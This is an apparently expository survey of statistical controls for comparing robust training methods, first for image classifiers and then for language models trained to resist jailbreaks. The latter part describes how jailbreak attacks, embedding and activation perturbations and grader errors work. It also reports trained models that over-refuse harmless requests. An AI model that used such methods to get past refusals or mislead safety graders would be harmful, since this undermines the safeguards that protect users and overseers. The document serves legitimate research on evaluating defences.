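In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Clean accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To test whether higher-scoring runs produced better networks, Jordan split the test set in half. The top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

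The runs behaved as if each network tossed a separate biased coin for every image. Suppose a share *e*ᵢ of runs misclassifies image *i*. If errors on different images are independent, the variance between runs on a fixed test set is the sum of *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ) divided by *n*². This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Any variance beyond the prediction comes from real differences in quality, which Jordan estimates as

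$$\sigma^2_{\text{true}}=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\sigma^2_{\text{test}}-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i(1-e_i)\Big)$$

The result is a standard deviation of 0.033 points on unlimited new images. Retraining this network many times and keeping the best run therefore raises the test score but barely improves performance on new images.

Jordan found two exceptions. When fine-tuning is unstable, as with the language model BERT-Large, networks from different seeds really differ in quality, by an estimated 2.08 points. Real differences also grow when the test images are unlike the training images. All these networks had ordinary training, so the results may not carry over to robust accuracy. The same formula would work for robust accuracy if researchers published which images each run classified correctly.

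Adversarially trained networks usually show a similar spread when training is stable. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points under PGD across five runs of a ResNet-18 on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, ten of Pan and Yao's 21 entries have standard deviations below 0.2 points under AutoAttack, but the other 11 range from 0.22 to 25.27. The attack's randomness causes much less variation. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) ran AutoAttack three times on a single robust network and reported a variation of only 0.01 points.

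Certified accuracy can vary far more between seeds than clean accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits. The standard deviation was 0.057 points for clean accuracy and 28.9 points for certified accuracy. Le and Cao also list 11 papers on certified robustness that give no confidence intervals and whose largest improvements are 2 to 10 points. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

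That conclusion goes too far, because their networks were trained in the ordinary way, without any method to make them easier to certify. The spread they report is also the largest across several perturbation limits. It occurs where about half the images can be certified and small differences between networks have the most effect. Networks with certified training vary much less. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, measured standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. The recommendation to report the spread still holds, because a single run can't show whether a method is stable.

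Seeds also cover only part of the randomness in an experiment. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, with 200 runs for each source within training. Drawing a different sample of data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search produced about as much as changing the initial weights. Three seeds with one training set and one tuned configuration therefore leave out two important sources of variance, the data sample and the hyperparameter search.

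### A half-point gap in the FastAT Benchmark

On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT with weight averaging scores 50.49% under AutoAttack and LIET scores 49.99%. Each has a standard deviation of 0.15 points over three seeds. The usual *t* statistic divides the gap by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{50.49-49.99}{\sqrt{0.15^2/3+0.15^2/3}}=\frac{0.50}{0.122}\approx 4.1$$

Three runs per method give four degrees of freedom. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur with probability 0.015, so PGD-AT's lead is significant at the usual 5% level.

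This calculation treats the 10,000 test images as fixed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that the spread between repeated runs on the same test items leaves out the uncertainty from choosing those items. Estimating that uncertainty requires the number of images on which only one of the two methods is correct, which Pan and Yao's tables do not give. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found substantial disagreement even between two runs of the same training procedure. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) found that weight averaging reduces this disagreement.

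Suppose that a PGD-AT network and a LIET network each match their method's average score, and that exactly one of them is correct on 8% of the images. The paired standard error is then 0.28 points, so the gap between their scores is 1.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. McNemar's test would not find a significant difference between these two networks.

Averaging over seeds and allowing for new images at the same time requires splitting the variance, as Wang does for language models. With *k* seeds per method,

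$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\Big(V_{\text{images}}+\frac{V_{\text{seeds}}}{k}\Big)$$

For a single pair of networks, the seed and image variances add up to about 0.08, the share of images that only one of the two networks gets right. If errors are independent, as in Jordan's experiments, each method contributes *n* × 0.0015² = 0.0225 to the seed variance. The seed variance for both methods is then 0.045, and the image variance is the remaining 0.035. With three seeds, the standard error is 0.22 points.

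| Question about the 0.50-point gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Probability if there is no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does PGD-AT do better on average over seeds, on these test images? | 0.12 | 4.1 | 0.015 |
| Would one PGD-AT network beat one LIET network on new images? | 0.28 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| Would PGD-AT do better on average over seeds, on new images? | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

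The top row supports the claim that PGD-AT has the higher average on the CIFAR-10 test set under this recipe. The middle row is the relevant one for someone choosing between two downloaded networks, and it does not settle the choice. A paper that recommends one method over the other needs the bottom row, but that result depends on the assumption that the networks differ on 8% of the images. If they differed on 12%, the gap would shrink to 1.7 standard errors. Measuring the actual percentage requires per-image results.

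The other two datasets do not strengthen the case. On CIFAR-100, PGD-AT leads by 0.26 points, with a seed-based probability of about 0.10. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET leads by 0.11 points, a difference well within chance variation. Bouthillier and colleagues describe a rule suited to comparisons on only a few datasets, under which a method counts as better if it improves results on all of them. Neither method meets this rule, because each trails the other on at least one dataset.

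### Two hundred comparisons at once

A table of 21 entries contains 210 pairs. If all the methods were equally good, about ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level, and a reader looking for interesting gaps would tend to find those pairs.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), which proposes a tool for robustness testing, used it on 21 tests, with a threshold of 0.0024. For 210 pairs the threshold is 0.00024, so PGD-AT's lead over LIET, with a p-value of 0.015, is no longer significant. With three seeds per method and standard deviations of 0.15, a gap would have to be at least about 1.5 points to be significant. PGD-AT with weight averaging leads plain PGD-AT by six points, which easily passes.

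Part of this severity comes from estimating each standard deviation from only three runs. Researchers can combine the estimates from several methods if their spreads are similar. Combining the ten steadiest entries gives a standard deviation of 0.144 with 20 degrees of freedom, and lowers the probability for the PGD-AT and LIET gap to about 0.0004. This is still above the threshold, even though using only the methods that happened to vary least makes the probability too low.

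Planning fewer comparisons helps more. If researchers decide before training to compare each of the 19 fast methods only with averaged PGD-AT, the threshold rises to 0.0026. If they test only whether LIET matches averaged PGD-AT, they need no correction. They have to choose the question before they see the results, because picking one pair from the finished table in effect means comparing all 210.

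For a large leaderboard, Bouthillier and colleagues advise highlighting every method within the significance bounds of the best one. Under the 8% assumption, this means highlighting every network within about 0.55 points of the top, which on CIFAR-10 would include NuAT, LIET and averaged PGD-AT.

### When some runs collapse

A mean and standard deviation summarize runs well when they cluster around one value, but single-step training sometimes produces a mixture of working and collapsed networks. Pan and Yao report ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If the two best of its three runs had similar scores, those scores were about 47% and the third was about 3%. One success and two equal failures would instead require a run at about 62%, far above every method in the benchmark.

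No ELLE run came near the mean of 32%. The standard 95% interval for that mean is −30% to 95%, which includes impossible values. Comparing ELLE with N-FGSM, which averages 47.77%, gives a *t* of only 1.05. One of the three ELLE networks was almost useless, yet a reader might conclude from this *t* that there is no evidence of a difference between the methods.

When the results are less extreme, the mean and standard deviation can hide the pattern across runs. FGSM with a random start has a mean of 43.09% and a standard deviation of 5.33 points. These figures fit two runs at 46.2% and one at 36.9%, which would suggest an occasional failure. They also fit one run at 49.2% and two at 40.0%, which would suggest an occasional success. Readers need the individual scores to distinguish these cases.

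Unstable training can also reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two methods, RepNoise and BECON, that aim to make a published language model resist harmful fine-tuning. Lower scores are better.

| Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 ± 14.84 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 ± 1.66 |

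The paper's main comparison used only the first seed, where RepNoise is clearly better. BECON is better with the other two, but the difference in means is less than one standard error. The three seeds therefore do not show that BECON is better on average, though they suggest that it is more consistent.

For methods that can collapse, papers should report every run's score and define failure before training, for example as an AutoAttack accuracy more than 10 points below the baseline's. They can then give the number of failures beside the average of the successful runs. Reporting only that average would favor methods that fail often, because failed runs would not lower their scores.

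Three seeds give little information about how often a method fails. If one run in three fails, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 1% to 91%. A method that fails one time in five has a 51% chance of showing no failures in three runs. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, a researcher needs 29 runs without a failure.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a comparison that a few extreme scores cannot dominate. They pair runs of the two methods and count how often method A wins:

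$$P(A>B)=\frac{\text{number of pairs in which A scores higher}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

They resample the pairs to get a confidence interval, and accept A as better if the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end above 0.75. In simulations based on their five tasks, comparing single runs wrongly found an improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real ones. The rule reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. However, the rule counts a loss by 0.1 points the same as a loss by 45, so someone worried about collapse also needs the failure rate.

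### Choosing the number of seeds

To plan an experiment, researchers need an estimate of the standard deviation σ between seeds and the smallest gap Δ that would matter to them. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the number of runs per method is approximately

$$k\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}+1$$

The extra run allows for having to estimate σ from the same data.

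| Standard deviation between seeds | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 0.25 points | Gap of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (LIET) | 3 | 7 | 37 |
| 0.23 (Gowal and colleagues' PGD-AT) | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| 0.62 (GradAlign) | 26 | 98 | 605 |

Three seeds are enough to detect a half-point gap between two steady methods, but far too few for methods as variable as GradAlign. A pilot of three runs gives only a rough estimate of σ. If the sample standard deviation is 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for σ is 0.08 to 0.94, so it is safer to plan with a value above 0.15.

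These numbers apply to a fixed test set, and more seeds cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images. In the 8% example, the standard error falls from 0.22 points with three seeds to 0.19 with an unlimited number. Even then, researchers would need a gap of about half a point to have an 80% chance of detecting it on new images. Detecting smaller gaps that reliably between such methods would take more test images.

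Under Bouthillier and colleagues' rule, detecting a true *P*(*A* > *B*) of 0.75 with error rates of 5% takes 29 runs per method. For normally distributed scores, that probability corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation (σ). On a fixed test set with a σ of 0.15, the gap is 0.14 points, which few users would care about. Their studies also resampled the data, which gives a larger σ, so the same probability requires a larger gap.

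Using the same seeds for both methods can save runs. Two runs that share a seed can share their data order, augmentation and sometimes initial weights, and subtracting their scores removes any effect they have in common. But with three seeds, pairing reduces the degrees of freedom from four to two, so the gap must exceed 4.3 standard errors instead of 2.8 to be significant. Pairing therefore helps only if the correlation between the two methods' scores is above about 0.58. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image-recognition system with paired seeds. The mean difference was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82, and the paper rightly does not call the versions equivalent.

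A further limit arises when all runs use settings from one search. Those settings may suit one method's search by luck, and every later run inherits that luck. If the scores have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ as a result, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The left-hand term shrinks as *k* grows, but the right-hand one approaches ρσ². Repeating the whole search for each run would remove the right-hand term, but in Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments this took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs after a single search. They recommend searching once and randomising everything else, including the data split. When they changed only the initial weights, the estimate was never more precise than one from about two repetitions of the full procedure, however many runs they added.

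### What a paper should publish

Readers cannot tell from error bars alone which uncertainty they cover. For example, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) responds to a conference's question about statistical significance by reporting intervals from resampled test items, and it treats those items as the only source of variance. This is reasonable for comparing its finished models, but it does not show what a second training run would produce.

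Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, are more explicit. They state that each of their three seeds changes the data split, the initial weights, the batch order and the attack, and that all methods share the seeds. They report results for each seed, along with sample standard deviations, and don't claim significance. This is sensible, because if two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on all three seeds a quarter of the time.

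A paper comparing robust training methods should publish the following.

- **Configurations tried.** The search ranges, the number of trials for each method, including abandoned ones, and every trial's validation score.
- **Selection rule.** How the researchers chose the settings and checkpoint, with which attack and on which validation images.
- **Planned comparisons.** The main comparison, the smallest gap of interest and the definition of a failed run, all fixed before the final tests.
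- **Per-seed results.** Clean and robust accuracy for every run, including failures, with a statement of what the seed changes. Any "±" should specify whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.
- **Per-image results.** For every run and test image, whether the network was correct without an attack and under each attack.
- **Compute.** The cost of one run, the total cost of tuning, and the hardware.
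- **Attack version.** The software version, limit, loss, steps, restarts and attack seed, or the verifier and its time limit.
- **Code and weights.** The training and evaluation code, the exact configuration files and the trained networks.

Papers rarely include per-image results, although they take little space. Recording success or failure under an attack takes one bit per image, so a file for all 63 CIFAR-10 networks in the FastAT Benchmark would be about 79 kilobytes. With that file, anyone could run McNemar's test on any pair of networks, separate the variation due to images from that due to seeds, and replace the assumed 8% with the real figure.

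## Applying the same controls to language models

Developers of language models normally train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the prompt, which is called jailbreaking. Robust training is further fine-tuning that aims to keep the model refusing even when a prompt is designed to get past its refusals. Papers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. The controls used for image classifiers still apply, but several are harder to meet because a language model outputs free text instead of a single label.

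### What the training methods optimise

Most of these methods fit a single loss, which *MixAT* (2025) sets out. For a harmful request *x*, the training data supply a harmful answer *y*<sub>h</sub> and a refusal *y*<sub>r</sub>. They also include harmless prompts *u* with ordinary answers *v*. If *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers *x* with *y*, the loss is

$$\log P_\theta(y_h\mid\hat x)-\log P_\theta(y_r\mid\hat x)-\log P_\theta(v\mid u),\qquad \hat x=\arg\max_{x'\in\mathcal N(x)}\log P_\theta(y_h\mid x')$$

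As in PGD-AT, an attacker first searches a permitted set 𝒩(*x*). The attacker looks for the version of the request that makes the harmful answer most likely. The weight update then makes that answer less likely and the refusal more likely, while the last term preserves ordinary answers. The methods differ mainly in what the set contains.

Training on adversarial prompts uses rewritten requests. Searching for them is slow because text cannot change in arbitrarily small steps. R2D2, one such method, takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters.

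*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which takes much less compute. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector called an embedding, and CAT adds a small change δ to these vectors. Gradient steps find δ quickly, although most of the altered vectors match no real text. MixAT applies the same kind of change to paraphrased requests as well as to the originals.

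Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) splits the model into an early part *f* and a late part *g*. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activations between them, so the model trains on *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ).

Circuit breaking has no attacker. It redirects the activations that harmful text produces and preserves those that harmless text produces. If *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ during training and *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>⁰ the activation in the original model, the two parts of the loss, as *Training with Honeypots* (2026) gives them, amount to

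$$\underbrace{\sum_\ell \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_\ell,\,r_\ell^{0})\big)}_{\text{harmful text}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sum_\ell \lVert r_\ell-r_\ell^{0}\rVert_2^2}_{\text{harmless text}}$$

The left-hand part of the loss reaches zero once the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. *Training with Honeypots* warns that a model may learn to shift its activations without making the harmful answer much less likely, in which case a low training loss would be weak evidence of robustness.

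### The base model and its earlier safety training

For language models, the backbone is a published model, including any safety training its developers gave it. In the *MixAT* experiments, before any robust training, plain harmful requests succeeded in 85% of test cases on Zephyr-7B and 25% on Llama3-8B. Comparing one method on Zephyr with another on Llama would mostly measure this difference between the backbones.

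The table gives some of the results for three base models. *MixAT* retrained the CAT and LAT models using public code. In the last column, a request counts as broken if at least one of seven kinds of test prompt produced a harmful answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and XSTest consists of 250 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse.

| Base model | Method | MMLU | XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests broken |
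|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 54.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | LAT | 55.4% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 55.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 60.8% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 58.0% | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama3-8B | LAT | 55.9% | 84.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 59.1% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 77.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
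| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 76.5% | 52.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LAT | 72.7% | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 75.6% | 40.4% | 15.0% |

CAT resists attacks better than LAT on Zephyr and worse on the other two models. Tuning may explain part of this reversal, because LAT was hard to tune on Zephyr. The gap on Llama is also only six of 40 requests. MixAT resists attacks much better than both methods on every base model.

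A comparison also has to use the same evaluation settings for every model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and token filter. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions placed before the user's prompt.

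### Training data that come with the method

New methods often use their own training prompts, so a higher score may come from the prompts rather than the algorithm. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Their method, DAT, is CAT applied to 1,600 harmful requests written by a second language model. They trained models with both methods, using the same number of weight updates and the same optimiser settings, then tested them on 100 harmful requests with five attacks. On Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of the requests with CAT and 36% with DAT. The training prompts alone account for this 52-point difference.

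Hu and colleagues also trained the same method on the 16 most effective generated prompts for each type of harm and, separately, on the 16 least effective. Compared at the same rate of answering harmless requests, the model trained on the most effective prompts resisted the strongest attack on 78% of requests, and the other model on 39%. Neither the generated prompts nor altering the embeddings was enough alone. Training on the generated prompts without altering the embeddings left the model open to attack on 88% of requests, and so did CAT, which alters the embeddings, with its usual prompts.

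DAT's advantage depends on one test attack, which produces its prompts by the same procedure that produced DAT's training data. The results for the other four attacks imply that at least one of them succeeded on between 13% and 17% of requests for CAT, between 8% and 18% for DAT, and between 4% and 10% for MixAT. Without the fifth attack, DAT would have no clear lead over CAT and would probably do worse than MixAT. The test requests came from a different collection than the training requests, so DAT had not simply memorised them, but it had been trained on prompts in the style of the fifth attack.

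Leakage can also affect measures of usefulness. Circuit breaking had the best XSTest score of the trained models in this comparison, but its training data include XSTest, so Hu and colleagues disregarded that score.

### Usefulness and refusal of harmless requests

For language models, measures of knowledge and helpfulness replace clean accuracy, because a model can keep its knowledge and still become unhelpful. On Llama3-8B, CAT lowered the MMLU score by less than three points but halved the share of XSTest requests that the model answered. Reporting only MMLU would hide most of this loss. Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on defences thoroughly examine the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness.

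Both measures are needed to recognise a broken model. One version of LAT on Zephyr reduced the share of breakable requests to 52.5%, better than CAT, but scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports a subtler case in models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly and can stop early. It compares two training objectives using the same data, schedule and settings, with three seeds each. With one objective, the models looked safe when stopped early in all three runs because they refused harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

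XSTest scores are not comparable between papers. Unmodified Llama3-8B scores 98.0% in *MixAT* and 66.0% in Hu and colleagues' results, so the two evaluations must differ in something other than the training method. In the *MixAT* table, LAT answers more harmless requests than MixAT on every base model but resists fewer attacks.

### Errors made by the grader

Someone has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Papers normally leave this to a grader, usually another language model. If a share *s* of answers is truly harmful, and the grader flags a share *t* of the harmful answers and *f* of the harmless ones, the measured success rate is

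$$s\,t+(1-s)\,f$$

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 10% of the time and the grader catches 90% of those answers. If it also wrongly flags 2% of one model's harmless answers and 12% of the other's, their measured rates are 10.8% and 19.8%. Repeated attempts make at least one such error more likely. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, there is a 63% chance that it will count at least one of a hundred harmless answers as a success.

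The choice of grader can change the result of a robustness comparison. Beyer and colleagues compared two common graders on 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. The gap between the graders varied by up to 24 points from model to model. They also reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. With automated grading, o1 was significantly more robust (87.5% against 78.9%, *p* ≈ 0.004). With human grading, the scores were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.38).

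Simple grading rules can also fail badly. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. This gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The list recognised only straight apostrophes, and 49 of the 102 Llama-3.1-8B answers counted as successful attacks were refusals with curly apostrophes. A language-model grader gave rates of 17.2% and 18.4%, respectively. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated that grader against human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

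*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers and found that four graders did little better than chance. That result applies to difficult cases, because people labelled only answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many obvious refusals that graders handle easily. People judged only 22% of the flagged answers to be harmful. Hu and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, but its error rate for CAT or DAT is unknown because none of the labelled answers came from adversarially trained models.

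Robust training can change a model's writing style, which can affect how graders score its answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that a change in style alone could raise the share of harmful answers a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. Circuit-broken models tend to produce garbled text in response to harmful requests, and Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that graders more often mislabel these models' answers as harmful. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting two graders and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new method. A new version of a proprietary grader can also drastically alter the results, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes.

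### No standard attack, and few test requests

Image researchers agree on perturbation limits such as 8/255 and on AutoAttack as a standard evaluation. For language models, Beyer and colleagues report no consensus on how to define the difficulty of breaking a model. Researchers choose their own sets of attacks, and adding an attack can raise but never lower the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds.

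Scores for the same attack may not be comparable across papers. *MixAT* and Hu and colleagues both tested CAT on Llama3-8B with an automated attack called PAIR. In one paper, PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests against the CAT model and 67.5% against the unmodified model. In the other, it succeeded on 13% and 30%. The first result suggests that CAT gives no protection against PAIR, and the second that CAT more than halves its success rate. The papers used different test requests, graders and training runs.

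Chance affects results much more for language models than for image classifiers. *MixAT* ran its attacks three times on the same CAT-trained Zephyr model, and the share of requests broken by at least one attack was 70%, 40% and 55%. Repeated runs of AutoAttack on an image classifier differed by about 0.01 points. Retraining with a different seed also changes the results. Three MixAT training runs were equally robust, at 12.5%, but the resulting models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests.

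The *MixAT* results also come from only 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 points. MixAT's lead over CAT on Llama3-8B is about six standard errors. Its lead over DualAT, a variant that trains on paraphrases and altered embeddings separately, is 12.5 points, or 1.2 standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between two models near 50% would require about 390 requests per model, or somewhat fewer if both models get the same requests. The 40 requests come from HarmBench, which has 240 suitable test requests.

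### Training budget and tuning

*MixAT* trained LAT for 100 steps, MixAT for 300 and CAT for 760, but unequal training does not explain MixAT's advantage. Training CAT on MixAT's shorter schedule left 75% of requests breakable on Zephyr, compared with 15% for MixAT. Applying the embedding changes to paraphrases in a tenth of the batches lowered the 75% to 22.5%.

Tuning is harder to equalise. Attacks succeeded on 40% of requests to the Llama3-8B model that LAT's developers released, but on 67.5% of requests to a version retrained from their code. The method's measured strength depends heavily on who trained the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) left out another method, ReFAT, because its reported results could not be reproduced reliably. Hu and colleagues chose all settings on CAT and reused them for DAT, which if anything favours CAT. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*,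 Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) say that each trained defence needs its own hyperparameter search, which takes substantial resources. This helps explain why equal searches are rare.

### Model size and compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided the need for a grader by studying mostly classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack, so inaccurate models did not seem less robust merely because of their ordinary errors.

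Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the compute needed to attack chat models successfully, also found that size alone does not consistently improve robustness.

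Howe and colleagues then applied the same adversarial training procedure to all the classifiers. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs to reach a given robustness. A comparison would therefore favour large models if the number of examples were held equal and small models if compute were.

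They also estimated how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a log-log plot, the slope was below 1 for every model size:

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,k},\qquad k<1$$

If *k* were 0.5, quadrupling the training compute would only force the attacker to double theirs. The curves shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues. The study covers only one training method, and they note that methods that use less compute, such as CAT and LAT, might change the slope.

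### Which controls the existing comparisons meet

A few recent studies hold the training data fixed as well as the base model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two methods on five reasoning models, using the same pairs of plain and disguised requests for both. One method trains the model's activations to match across each pair, and the other trains its outputs to match. Under attacks tailored to the defence, the activation method still resisted nearly all attempts on most models while the output method became much weaker, a difference that the training data cannot explain.

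OpenAI ran a similar controlled comparison on a larger scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). It trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that stays safe. The paper also compares o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which it acknowledges differ in many other ways.

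| Study | Held equal | Not held equal, or not covered |
|---|---|---|
| *MixAT* | Base model, attacks, test requests | Training prompts, number of steps, tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | Base model, weight updates, optimiser settings, attacks, grader | Training prompts, separate tuning |
| *Activation Consistency Training* | Base models, training pairs, grader | Only two methods |
| *Running Fewer Loops* | Data, schedule, settings, number of seeds | One unusual architecture, no separate tuning |
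| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* | Architecture, pretraining, amount of safety training | Safety-training targets, which are part of the method |
| Howe and colleagues | Training procedure, tasks, attacks | One method, mostly classification |

None of these studies trains the main families (CAT, LAT, circuit breaking and adversarial prompts) on the same prompts with an equal search for each. Crossing four methods with two sets of training prompts, two base models and three seeds would take 48 runs. *MixAT* reports costs of $7 to $32 a run for CAT and LAT on Llama3-8B. At those rates, training would cost about $340 to $1,550. Testing would cost far more. *MixAT* estimates that running one of its stronger attacks on all 240 requests would take six days on an A100 GPU for a single model. At the $1.50 an hour implied by its training costs, that is about $216 per model, or $10,400 for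 all 48.
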